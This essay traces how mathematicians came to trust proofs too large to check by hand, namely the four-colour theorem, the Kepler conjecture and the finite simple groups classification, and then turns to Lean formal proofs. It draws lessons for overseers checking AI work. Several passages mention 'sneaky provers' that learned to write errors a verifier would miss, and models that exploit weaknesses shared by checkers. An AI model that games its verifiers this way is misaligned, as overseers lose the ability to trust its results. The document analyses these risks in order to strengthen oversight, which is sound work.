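After Heawood's discovery, the country with five neighbours was the only unsolved case. Nobody could show that it was reducible, so later mathematicians replaced it with larger configurations. To prove that the new lists were unavoidable, Heinrich Heesch developed a method called *discharging*. Each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, so a country with five neighbours has 1 and a country with seven has −1. By Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12. Moving charge between neighbours doesn't change the total, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge.

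Suppose every country on a map has at least five neighbours. Call a country with five neighbours a pentagon and one with six a hexagon, and suppose that no pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Move a fifth of each pentagon's charge to each of its neighbours. The pentagons end with 0 and the hexagons stay at 0. A country with seven neighbours has at most three pentagons around it, because no two pentagons touch, so it ends with at most −1 + 3/5 = −0.4. Larger countries end even lower. No country then has a positive charge, which is impossible. Every map therefore contains a country with fewer than five neighbours, two touching pentagons, or a pentagon touching a hexagon.

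This list is unavoidable, but it doesn't prove the theorem. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) explains that swapping colours can't show that two touching pentagons are reducible. In 1913 George Birkhoff found a larger configuration for which swapping does work, made up of four pentagons inside a ring of six other countries. Checking such a configuration means going through every colouring of the ring and showing that it either leaves suitable colours for the inside or can be turned into one that does. A ring of six has 31 colourings, ignoring which colour is which, so a person can do this by hand. A ring of 14 has almost 200,000, and Appel and Haken needed rings of that size.

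They therefore had a computer check that the configurations were reducible, which took about 1,200 hours. Published counts of the configurations range from 1,476 to 1,936. People checked by hand that the list was unavoidable, working through about ten thousand arrangements of countries around one with a positive charge. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, reports that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and that nobody seemed worried about errors in it.

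Some people did worry about the hand calculations. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, recount a talk about the proof by Haken's son at Berkeley in 1977. According to Appel, listeners over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that one with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

Haken had another reason for confidence. Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* that Haken said he could almost always tell at a glance whether a configuration was reducible, and could easily replace any on the list that turned out not to be. If Haken was right, a single mistake in the list would not have ruined the proof. But other mathematicians couldn't inspect his intuition, so it gave them little reason to accept the result.

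### Whether it was a proof at all

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. He started from three traditional features of proofs: they convince mathematicians, a mathematician can survey them, and someone could write them out in formal logic. He granted that Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalisable, but denied that anyone can survey it, because checking the computer's work would take more than a lifetime.

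Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" sometimes to mean taking in the whole argument and sometimes to mean checking every step. Appel and Haken's proof is surveyable only in the first sense. A reader can understand why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem without checking that any of the configurations are reducible.

Long proofs by hand raise the same difficulty. Paulson points out that mathematicians today must trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. Readers can divide the checking among themselves, each relying on the others' word, so no one needs to check all of it. The part of Appel and Haken's proof done by hand could have been divided this way.

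The computer's part is too large for people to check by hand, even in the shorter proof that later replaced theirs. Gonthier reports that this proof has 633 configurations, of which 137 have a ring of 14 countries and require about 20 million cases each. At one case a minute, the 2.7 billion cases for those 137 alone would take one person about 23,000 years of full-time work. A thousand readers could finish in 23 years, but if they made one slip in every thousand cases, they would make 2.7 million slips, so their check would be much less reliable than running the program.

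Tymoczko concluded that the proof includes something like an experiment, because nobody can survey it. Mathematicians believe the computer's result because they believe the machine worked and the program was right, and they know such things only from experience. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that this is nothing new, because a person who does a long calculation on paper also relies on experience, such as having found their own arithmetic reliable. Edward Swart compared the theorem with ordinary proofs by cases, in which a mathematician lists all the possibilities and confirms each one. He argued that the method is the same whether the list is short enough to check mentally or so long that it needs a computer.

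Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A difficult proof doesn't become a different kind of proof because another mathematician can't follow it, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. This is a good answer to the claim that the meaning of "proof" has changed, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to accept the result. That person needs to know whether the computer has produced a correct proof, and can learn this only by checking it or by trusting someone else's check.

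Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem *a posteriori* (from experience) rather than *a priori* (by reasoning alone), and that mathematics therefore loses its special certainty. Swart (1980) held that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them, but also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Dag Prawitz accepted that knowledge of the theorem is partly a posteriori, but denied that this makes it less certain. He noted that a computer's report of finding a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

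Prawitz's distinction is the one that matters to an overseer. Whether knowledge is a priori doesn't determine how likely it is to be wrong. Tymoczko was right that belief in the theorem depends partly on machines working properly, but Kempe's proof was wrong even though it used no machine and a reader could survey all of it.

### How the doubts were removed

Over the next three decades, mathematicians rebuilt the proof twice. Each version gave programs more of the checking, as this table shows.

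| Proof | Configurations | What people have to check | What programs check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,476 to 1,936, by different counts | That the list is unavoidable | That each configuration is reducible |
| Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, 1997 | 633 | The general argument and the programs | Reducibility and the hard cases of unavoidability |
| Gonthier, 2005 | 633 | The statement of the theorem and its definitions | The whole proof |

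Appel and Haken admitted that their papers were hard to check. In a 1986 article they described 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche, and added that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail". Robin Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the most thorough attempt he knew of was by Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student. Schmidt checked about 40% of the part on unavoidability in the year allowed for his master's thesis.

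Schmidt found an error in the part of the proof done by hand rather than by computer, and rumours spread that the proof had failed. Appel and Haken replied in 1986 that the error did not threaten the result, and described a routine for correcting mistakes of this kind. In 1989 they published a corrected version as a book. It fixed the known errors, but others might have remained because nobody outside the project had checked everything.

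Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Thomas also tried to verify the proof, but soon gave up and wrote their own. They kept the general method but cut the list to 633 configurations and the rules for moving charge from 487 to 32. They also had a computer check the long case analysis for unavoidability, which had been the main source of doubt about the hand calculations. They wrote this analysis in about 13,000 lines of a formal language. A person could read and check any one line, but Thomas says he and his colleagues lacked the persistence to check them all.

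Other people then confirmed the computer results. Two of Thomas's students checked one half each, one of them using a new program written in a different language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar, wrote his own programs and confirmed both halves. The computation took only a few hours on ordinary equipment, so a sceptic could easily repeat it.

This largely removed the doubt about unchecked hand calculations, but left some doubt about the programs, the compiler (which translates a program into instructions for the machine) and the hardware. Thomas argued that a computer error was far less likely than a human one, because the same error would have to appear on every machine and system that had run the programs. Gonthier objected that rerunning the same code can't reveal a programmer's mistake, the most common cause of computer error. His objection is weaker for the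 programs that other people wrote independently, since two programmers would have to make mistakes that led to the same wrong result. This could still happen if both misunderstood the same part of the argument.

Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, set out to remove this doubt too. In 2000 he tried to prove formally that part of the 1997 proof's code was correct, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every logical step. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. To address this, he formalised the entire proof of the theorem, finishing in 2005. The computer-heavy part on reducibility was the easiest, taking a few months of part-time work. The theory of maps that the rest of the proof depended on took a few years.

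A sceptic no longer has to read the proof or the programs that check the cases, but still has to confirm that the statement Gonthier proved is the four-colour theorem. He first proved a version about abstract structures that represent maps, but its definitions were so technical that a reader had to work through about 5,000 lines to be sure what it meant. He therefore added a final version about regions of the plane, which depends on about 40 lines of basic topology and 100 lines of assumptions about real numbers. The sceptic must also trust Coq, but many people use it for other proofs, so its errors have more chances to be noticed than errors in a program written for a single theorem.

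The history of the theorem is useful for AI because it shows how mathematicians came to accept a result that nobody could check by hand. They gained confidence from a simpler argument, programs that other people wrote independently, and a formal proof that left much less to read. Rerunning the original program would not have been enough. The process took 29 years, from 1976 to 2005, and an overseer who has to act on an answer will rarely have that long.

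We can't tell from this case how often results of this kind are right. It is a single theorem, and famous partly because its proof held up. The errors in the proof were also accidental. Appel and Haken's program was not rewarded for convincing anyone, unlike the sneaky provers in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, which learned to write mistakes that a verifier would miss. Independent checks work well against accidental errors because different checkers tend to make different mistakes, but they protect less against a model that has learned to exploit a weakness the checkers share.

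### Wanting to know why

Better checking could address doubts about whether the theorem was true, but not the complaint that nobody understood why. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston attributed the controversy mostly to people wanting a proof they could understand, in addition to knowing that the theorem was true. He thought they had little doubt about the theorem or its proof.

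This fits some of the critics better than others. At a Royal Society meeting in 2004, Lipton heard several leading mathematicians, including Michael Atiyah and Jean-Pierre Serre, argue against computer-aided proofs. They mainly argued, Paul Cohen most strongly, that a proof should give insight into a problem as well as confirm that something is true. But the listeners at Berkeley had doubted that the proof was correct, and Schmidt's error led to rumours that it had failed. According to Scientific American, *The New York Times* at first refused to report the 1976 announcement because proofs of the theorem "were all false anyway". Thurston seems right about why the dissatisfaction lasted, but he probably underestimated the early doubt.

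Formal proof gave mathematicians some understanding as well as certainty. Gonthier reports that having to spell out every step led him to simplify parts of the argument and to find what he believed was a new definition of a planar map. These discoveries helped mathematicians understand the proof but did not explain why four colours are enough. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the theorem as one of the most famous problems that mathematicians keep returning to after solving them.

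The latest proof offers more insight than earlier ones, which showed only that every map contains at least one place where it can be simplified without making it easier to colour. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they occur even in large areas where the redistributed charge is zero. A computer can therefore simplify a map in many places at once, which reduces the time needed to colour a map of n countries from a multiple of n² to a multiple of n log n. For a million countries, this means roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

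The new proof gives more understanding but is harder to check by machine. It uses more than 8,200 configurations, and no person needs to look at any of them. Programs check that the configurations are reducible and search more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, sorted into groups, for places where none of the configurations appears. This takes a couple of hours on a computer with 256 processing cores. Inoue and colleagues intend people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs. They have not produced a formal proof, because the computation needs a fast language such as C++, and they would need a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries. They asked Google's Gemini to check their work, but warn that this does not guarantee the work is correct.

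## Two more cases: the Kepler conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups

Appel and Haken's proof was published although few mathematicians had read it in detail. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998, again with a computer, a panel of referees tried to check everything and gave up after four years. The classification of finite simple groups was instead hard to check because of the length of the proofs people had written by hand.

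### From infinitely many balls to a thousand inequalities

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Hales announced his proof in an e-mail headed *Kepler conjecture* (1998). His student Samuel Ferguson had done parts of the proof. Hales warned his colleagues that nobody had refereed it yet.

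A packing has infinitely many balls, so the proof has to reduce the problem to one ball and its neighbours. Jeffrey Lagarias explains in his introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011) why the proof can't simply give each ball the space that is closer to its centre than to any other. Twelve balls can surround another so tightly that it fills 75.5% of its space, more than the 74% the conjecture allows for a whole packing. Such a tight spot must leave looser ones nearby, so the measure of density has to share space among neighbouring balls. Hales and Ferguson needed 49 pages to define theirs, and they accepted an inelegant definition because it reduced the amount of calculation.

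They then supposed that some cluster of balls beats the limit, and recorded which of its balls are close together as a *graph*, a diagram of dots joined by lines. A program listed just over 5,000 graphs that could come from such a cluster. For nearly all of these graphs, other programs showed that no real cluster fits.

They did this by loosening the conditions on a cluster to make them easy to test. Suppose the conditions were x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If we replace x² with a new variable y and require only that y ≥ 4, the conditions become x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4. But x + y is then at least 6, so these conditions can't all hold, and no x meets the original ones either. Problems of this kind are called *linear programs*, and the proof used about 100,000 of them.

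The proof also relies on about a thousand inequalities, usually with up to six variables, that must hold at every point of some range. Each range contains infinitely many points, so a computer checks them with *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers instead of single points. For example, suppose we want to prove that x² + 1.5 > x for every x from 0 to 2. Over the whole range, the left side is at least 1.5 and the right side is at most 2, so these bounds don't prove the claim. Splitting the range in half does prove it. From 0 to 1, the left side is at least 1.5 and the right side is at most 1. From 1 to 2, the left side is at least 2.5 and the right side is at most 2. With six variables, halving every range produces 64 boxes and halving again produces 4,096, so the hard inequalities take a great deal of computing.

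### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, invited Hales to submit the proof. Most papers have one to three referees, but the editors appointed twelve, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 1999 they began work on 250 pages of text and more than 3 gigabytes of code and data. Much of the work took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

*Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports that the review ended with Fejes Tóth telling the journal that he was 99% certain of the proof but that the panel could not certify it. "We failed," said Robert MacPherson, one of the editors. The referees had found what Hales said they would wherever they looked, but there was too much to check. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

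*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) describes what the referees faced. Hales's programs had more than 50,000 lines and Ferguson's had 137,000, many of them copies of one another, while the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000. The calculations consisted of thousands of runs of separate programs in half a dozen languages, and some are hard to find in the code. Because computers of the time could barely do the work, Hales and Ferguson optimised the programs heavily to finish in days or weeks instead of months. This made the programs faster but harder to read, especially as there was often no comment explaining the changes.

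The text was also hard to read. MacPherson asked for a clearer manuscript, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. When the refereeing ended, MacPherson wrote to Hales that one could only speculate whether a clearer manuscript would have led to a definite answer. If it would have, the revision would have been worthwhile, since it would have taken two authors a year, while twelve referees spent four years without reaching a definite answer.

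The 99% is hard to interpret. As with the conference timetable described earlier, random checks can easily miss a single fault. If one of the thousand inequalities were false and the referees had tested 300 of them at random, they would have had a 70% chance of missing it. MacPherson quoted a comparison of the proof with a telephone directory, where checking some of the entries tells you little about the others. But a false inequality would not necessarily have ruined the proof. Hales says that he and Ferguson had extraordinary freedom in choosing the inequalities, so they could perhaps have replaced a false one, as Haken thought he could replace a faulty configuration.

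Quick refereeing had already failed once on the Kepler conjecture. Wu-Yi Hsiang announced a proof in 1990, and reviewers for the *Annals* found difficulties in it. Another journal received the 93-page paper in November 1992 and published it by the end of 1993. Hales and others then published objections, including explicit counterexamples.

### What the journal published

The *Annals of Mathematics* published a 121-page abridged version of Hales's proof in 2005 (volume 162, issue 3). The full proof appeared the following year in *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, nearly eight years after Hales had submitted it.

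Accounts differ on whether the *Annals* attached a disclaimer to the paper. Science (2005) reported that the editor was publishing it with one, but that report came out in March, eight months before the paper. *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, written after publication, says that the editors first planned a disclaimer but left it out.

They did issue a general policy, which is still on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the traditional way. They may not check the code line by line, but they examine what the authors did to prevent errors, such as using interval arithmetic, repeating calculations, and writing code that an interested person can easily see does what they claim. The authors must also submit the code and its output, which the journal keeps online. The journal therefore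 certifies the precautions taken with the computer part and leaves checking its result to anyone who wants to do so.

Hales and Ferguson had taken some of these precautions. They used interval arithmetic, and each wrote his own programs for the inequalities so they could compare results.

Poonen (2018) quotes a review of the *Annals* paper as saying that most mathematicians assumed the whole proof was correct.

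### The Flyspeck project

Hales was frustrated by the delay and wanted to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the conjecture. (The name is a word that contains the letters F, P and K, for "formal proof of Kepler".)

The team first had to write a version of the argument with nothing left out, which they called the *blueprint*. As Hales spelt out the original proof, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide up the space around the balls. Hales rebuilt the proof on it and cut the text to about 300 pages, but the computer's search for graphs now had to go through 2 billion of them instead of 20 million. In the 1990s, when computing was scarce, he had let the argument become more complicated to reduce the computing.

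*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) is the official account of the project's checks on the text, the list of graphs, the linear programs and the inequalities. The inequalities were the slowest part. An ordinary program could check them in about 10 hours, but the proof assistant HOL Light, which has to prove every piece of arithmetic as a small theorem, needed about 5,000 processor-hours. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated this calculation and got identical results.

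The team checked the list of graphs in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and translated the resulting theorem into HOL Light by hand. The HOL Light proof uses the translated theorem as an assumption. Hales calls the translation the weakest link in the project, although it involved no mathematical reasoning.

The work took an estimated 20 person-years. The team announced its completion on 10 August 2014, according to the Flyspeck project page, and the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* in 2017.

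### The errors it found

Along the way, the team corrected hundreds of small errors and one serious one. The serious error was in a central part of the original argument, which relied on the claim that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons, whose sides meet only at the corners, without loss of generality. The reasoning behind that claim was incomplete, and completing it took a new argument of about 13 pages.

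This gap was in the written mathematics. In 2004 Rachel Thomas had reported that the referees had successfully checked the theoretical part but could not check the computer part. They had evidently not read the theoretical part closely enough to notice the gap. Members of the team found it while preparing the blueprint, when they had to write out steps the original had skipped.

The code did better, although the referees had only glanced at the 2,000 or so lines of Java that produced the list of graphs. The formal check showed that the list was complete, though it contained 5,128 graphs when 2,771 would have been enough. The check also found a bug in a shortcut that exploited symmetry. The original calculation had never run the faulty lines, so its output was correct, but the bug made an early draft of the blueprint miss two graphs.

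With the four-colour theorem, too, people had worried about the computer, but the error Schmidt found was in the part done by hand. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an overseer should not assume the part of a proof written in ordinary prose is the safe part.

The formal proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the 1998 proof was correct. The team says it can't assert that the original text or its code is free of errors, because it formalised a different argument. This doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true.

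### A proof spread over five hundred articles

A *group* is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone, such as the six rotations that leave a regular hexagon looking the same. Some groups break down into smaller ones. Every rotation of the hexagon combines a turn of 0° or 180° with a turn of 0°, 120° or 240°, so this group is made from a group of two rotations and a group of three. Mathematicians call a group *simple* if it doesn't break down into smaller ones, as with the five rotations of a regular pentagon. Simple groups are to finite groups roughly what primes are to whole numbers.

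The classification theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic* groups.

The proof of the classification has no single text. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) counts more than 100 authors and 500 journal articles. Most of the articles appeared between 1955 and 1983, according to Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995). *Science* gives the length as 10,000 pages, and other estimates are higher. Someone who checked five pages every working day would need eight years to read 10,000 pages and would also have to master the methods of a hundred specialists.

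One early step in the proof took 255 pages. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every group with an odd number of members is built only from simple groups like the pentagon's rotations. Any other simple group must therefore have an even number of members, a fact later authors could use. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), a survey by Hales, describes Feit and Thompson's paper as setting off an avalanche of long and complex proofs.

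David Goldschmidt, who contributed to the classification, told Science that peer review stops working once a paper reaches hundreds or thousands of pages. Readers could at least divide up the classification, since it consists of many cases, each dealing with one kind of possible simple group. But even if each case is checked, someone still has to check that the cases cover every possible simple group.

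### The quasithin case

In the early 1980s group theorists announced that the proof was complete, but *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) recounts that the analysis of one class, the *quasithin* groups, turned out to be unfinished. Until someone finished it, the list could have been missing a quasithin simple group.

Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling 1,221 pages, about an eighth of the usual estimate for the whole proof. They found no new groups, so the theorem had been true all along, but mathematicians had called it a theorem for about twenty years before anyone had fully proved it. In an article that same year, reprinted in part in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that the classification was "not an ordinary proof" and had been a bit controversial even in the eighties.

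The gap in the Kepler proof was a flawed step in a text that the referees had. The quasithin gap was a missing part of the classification proof, so it could have existed even if every published article was correct. Finding it took someone who kept track of the whole plan.

*The Classification*, a page by the mathematician Mark Ronan, quotes a remark that raises a different worry, that someone working on one of the cases may have wrongly ruled out a group because they had no strong belief that it existed. Nearly everyone expected the list to be complete, so readers were hoping for an argument that a new group was impossible. An overseer who expects a particular answer from an AI system could make the same mistake.

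### Using a theorem before its proof is complete

Group theorists were already using the classification before 2004. A typical application starts with a question about all finite groups, reduces it to a question about simple groups, and then goes through the list of them. *Finite groups that are the product of every pair of non-conjugate maximal subgroups are soluble* (2026), for example, proves the statement in its title by excluding the infinite families and the 26 sporadic groups in turn.

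If Aschbacher and Smith had found a 27th sporadic group, results of this kind would have become uncertain all at once. Repairing them would often have required only checking the new group, since the work on all the others would still have been valid.

Authors can make such a repair easier by saying exactly what depends on the classification. *A new solvability criterion for finite groups* (2011) states that all its main results depend on it, but that one theorem's proof for the known simple groups does not. A reader who doubted that the classification was complete could still rely on that part of the proof.

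*Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook*, a collection that group theorists have kept up since 1965, now uses a similar label. Its 21st issue marks some solutions as unverified AI solutions and invites readers to check them. The editors will mark a solution as proper if a reader confirms it and delete it if a reader finds a mistake.

A label on a result helps only if papers that use the result repeat the label. Suppose one paper states that its theorem depends on the classification, and a second paper uses the theorem without repeating this. Readers of the second paper won't know that it also depends on the classification. The more useful an unchecked result is, the more often this will happen.

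### Rewriting the proof while its experts are alive

In the 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began to rewrite the proof as a single series of books with more of the detail filled in. This *second-generation* proof had reached about 5,000 pages by 2018. According to *Quantitative characterization of finite simple groups* (2023), Solomon wrote in 2020 that the series would have more than 12 volumes and that he expected it to be complete by 2025. The tenth volume appeared in 2023, so at least three remained.

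The authors are also running out of time. An author who was 30 in 1983, when the last of the original articles came out, was 73 in 2026. Gorenstein died in 1992, and Solomon had already retired when he reported on the project's progress in 2018. A ten-thousand-page proof is of little use to mathematicians who no longer know the methods or which articles to trust. Legibility depends on readers as well as on the text, so a proof that experts could check in 1983 may be impossible for anyone to check in 2050.

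A formal proof would depend less on the memory of experts, but only a small part of one exists. In 2012, Gonthier and his collaborators finished formalizing Feit and Thompson's theorem, whose original proof takes up 255 of the 10,000 pages. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) lists further work, including a public repository that reports machine-checked certificates of the size and simplicity of fourteen sporadic groups. These certificates confirm entries on the list, but most of the original proof is needed to show that the list is complete. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes an effort to build large formal theories from the mathematical literature, with the whole classification as its goal. It thanks Lyons and Solomon for their advice, which may not be available to a later project.

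### Substitutes for a single reader

People couldn't finish checking the computer calculations in the Kepler proof or the human-written arguments in the classification. Mathematicians still turned to much the same substitutes in both cases for a reader who could check everything.

| Substitute | Kepler conjecture | Classification | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of referees | Twelve people for four years | None for the proof as a whole | Whatever the panel is too tired to reach |
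| Divided reading | A seminar tested selected steps | Specialists worked on separate cases | A case that nobody has finished |
| Conditional use | The journal printed the text and left the code to its readers | Authors stated that their results depended on it | Dependence that nobody recorded |
| Rewriting | The blueprint, after 2003 | The second-generation proof, since the 1980s | Errors in older results that the new text takes for granted |
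| Formal proof | Complete in 2014 | Feit and Thompson's theorem only | A statement that doesn't mean what readers think |

The two communities accepted very different delays. Hales waited seven years to see his proof in the *Annals* and sixteen for a formal one. This was hard on him, but it probably held up few other people, because the conjecture was mainly a goal in itself. Group theorists, however, needed the classification to prove other things. If they had refused to use it until 2004, they would have gone without two decades of results that depended on it, and they would still be waiting if they required a formal proof.

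Using the classification early was reasonable because a mistake would have been easy to undo. A false theorem in group theory harms nobody before it is corrected, and authors who recorded their assumptions can find which results need repair. An overseer can treat an AI system's unchecked answer the same way if it is a lemma in a longer argument or code still in a test environment. The method doesn't help when someone has to act on an answer immediately and can't undo the action.

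## Machine-checked proof: what it costs and what it leaves to trust

Mathematicians used formal proofs to settle their doubts about the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Writing such a proof took specialists years, but AI systems now do it in days or weeks, so an overseer can realistically ask for one if somebody can state the question exactly.

### Statement, proof and kernel

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and check them. Lean is the usual choice for AI systems. A Lean file contains statements and their proofs, as in this small example:

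```
import Mathlib

def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : IsOdd 3 := ⟨1, rfl⟩

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a library of more than 200,000 theorems. The next defines a number as odd if it is one more than twice some number k (∃ means "there exists"). The first theorem states that 3 is odd. Its proof, in angle brackets, gives 1 as the value of k, and `rfl` means that both sides of the equation compute to the same number. The *kernel*, the small part of Lean that does the final checking, computes 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3 and accepts the proof. If the proof gave 2 instead, the kernel would get 5 and reject it. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a talk by the system's chief architect, shows Lean rejecting this mistake.

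The second theorem states that the square of any odd number is odd. The kernel can't test every odd number, so the theorem needs a general argument. The proof takes the k for which n = 2k + 1 and uses 2k² + 2k as the matching number for n². The last step is to show that (2k + 1)² equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. The word `ring` calls a *tactic*, a program that looks for proof steps, here using the rules of algebra.

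Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Lean turns the author's instructions into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel to check. So a faulty tactic can waste an author's time, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. In their lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design a natural fit for AI, because whatever wrote the proof doesn't have to be trusted.

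The prover therefore does nearly all the work, and it can be arbitrarily clever and unreliable. The kernel applies fixed rules and doesn't need to understand the mathematics. A model in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments could learn to write mistakes that a trained verifier would miss, but a persuasive style has no effect on a kernel. The kernel also can't check a correct argument in ordinary prose until somebody translates it, and the extra effort goes into that translation.

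### What formalisation has cost

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about a working week (quoted in Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). The table compares this estimate with some of the best-known projects.

| Date | What was formalised | Who did it | Time or labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 estimate | One textbook page | One person | One working week |
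| 2000–2005 | Four-colour theorem | Mainly one researcher | About 5 years |
| 2006–2012 | Feit and Thompson's odd-order theorem | About 15 people | 6 years |
| 2003–2014 | Kepler conjecture | A large team | About 20 person-years |
| 2020–2022 | Liquid Tensor Experiment | A team of volunteers | About 18 months |
| Early 2026 | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | AI | 2 weeks |
| August 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of AI agents | 11 days |
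| September 2026 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | AI | 17 hours |

The Kepler project took roughly three working weeks per page of its 300-page blueprint, three times as long as a textbook page takes. Some of that time went into checking calculations that the blueprint only describes.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began when Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of one of his theorems, which he still slightly doubted. Johan Commelin led the team that produced it. According to de Moura, the team checked and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and it needed only minor corrections. People can therefore divide the labour as a model and a kernel do. A team can check an argument that none of its members could have found, as long as Lean confirms each piece.

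The AI-written proof of the densest way to pack equal balls in 24 dimensions has more than 200,000 lines of code. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far larger. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

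The only mathematics people wrote for that project was the one-line goal, though they sometimes told the agents what to work on next. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved. The agents succeeded on a platform that kept a graph of which statements depended on which. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, and that this caught several false statements early.

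The agents produced about six billion output tokens. These would cost $300,000 at $50 per million, which is about the price of a comparable public model, not counting the text the agents read or the computing that Lean needed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has £1 million to spend over five years on formalising the theorem, and in Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. He describes the literature behind the proof as thousands of pages. Even at the textbook rate, one person would need more than 40 years to formalise 2,000 pages.

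These two costs covered different work. Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, but also to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and write a guide for exploring the modern proof. Anthropic proved the whole theorem by an older route, in code that Mathlib would not yet accept. Its agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other, so their 11 days of work relied on years of earlier human work.

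Elapsed time can exaggerate the saving. Cook assumes that research papers take 20 times as long per page to formalise as textbooks, so OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take a person 132,800 hours. OpenAI took 17 hours, and Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But this compares a person's working hours with elapsed time, during which many agents worked at once. A comment under the post puts the computing at $1 million to $2 million, about the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time, though it gives no source. By that estimate, the saving is about thirteenfold. Smaller jobs can be cheap. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

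### A certificate of 200 terabytes

A proof can be far too long for anyone to read and still be easy to trust if each step is simple. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour.

The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) has a single colour. A list of the colours is enough to prove this, because anyone can check each triple against it. No such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and no similar list can show that. Heule and his colleagues' program ran for two days on 800 processors and wrote a proof of about 200 terabytes. A person who read one page of 3,000 characters every minute during working hours would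 need more than half a million years to finish it. The researchers also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which others can regenerate the proof and check it by program.

Mathematicians can't learn from the proof why 7,825 is the limit, but an overseer who only needs the answer loses nothing by this. Lean proofs are also getting larger. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one project has more than 50 million lines, that some people are proposing libraries of over a billion, and that the current way of using outside checkers won't handle proofs of that size.

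### Proving in prose and proving in Lean

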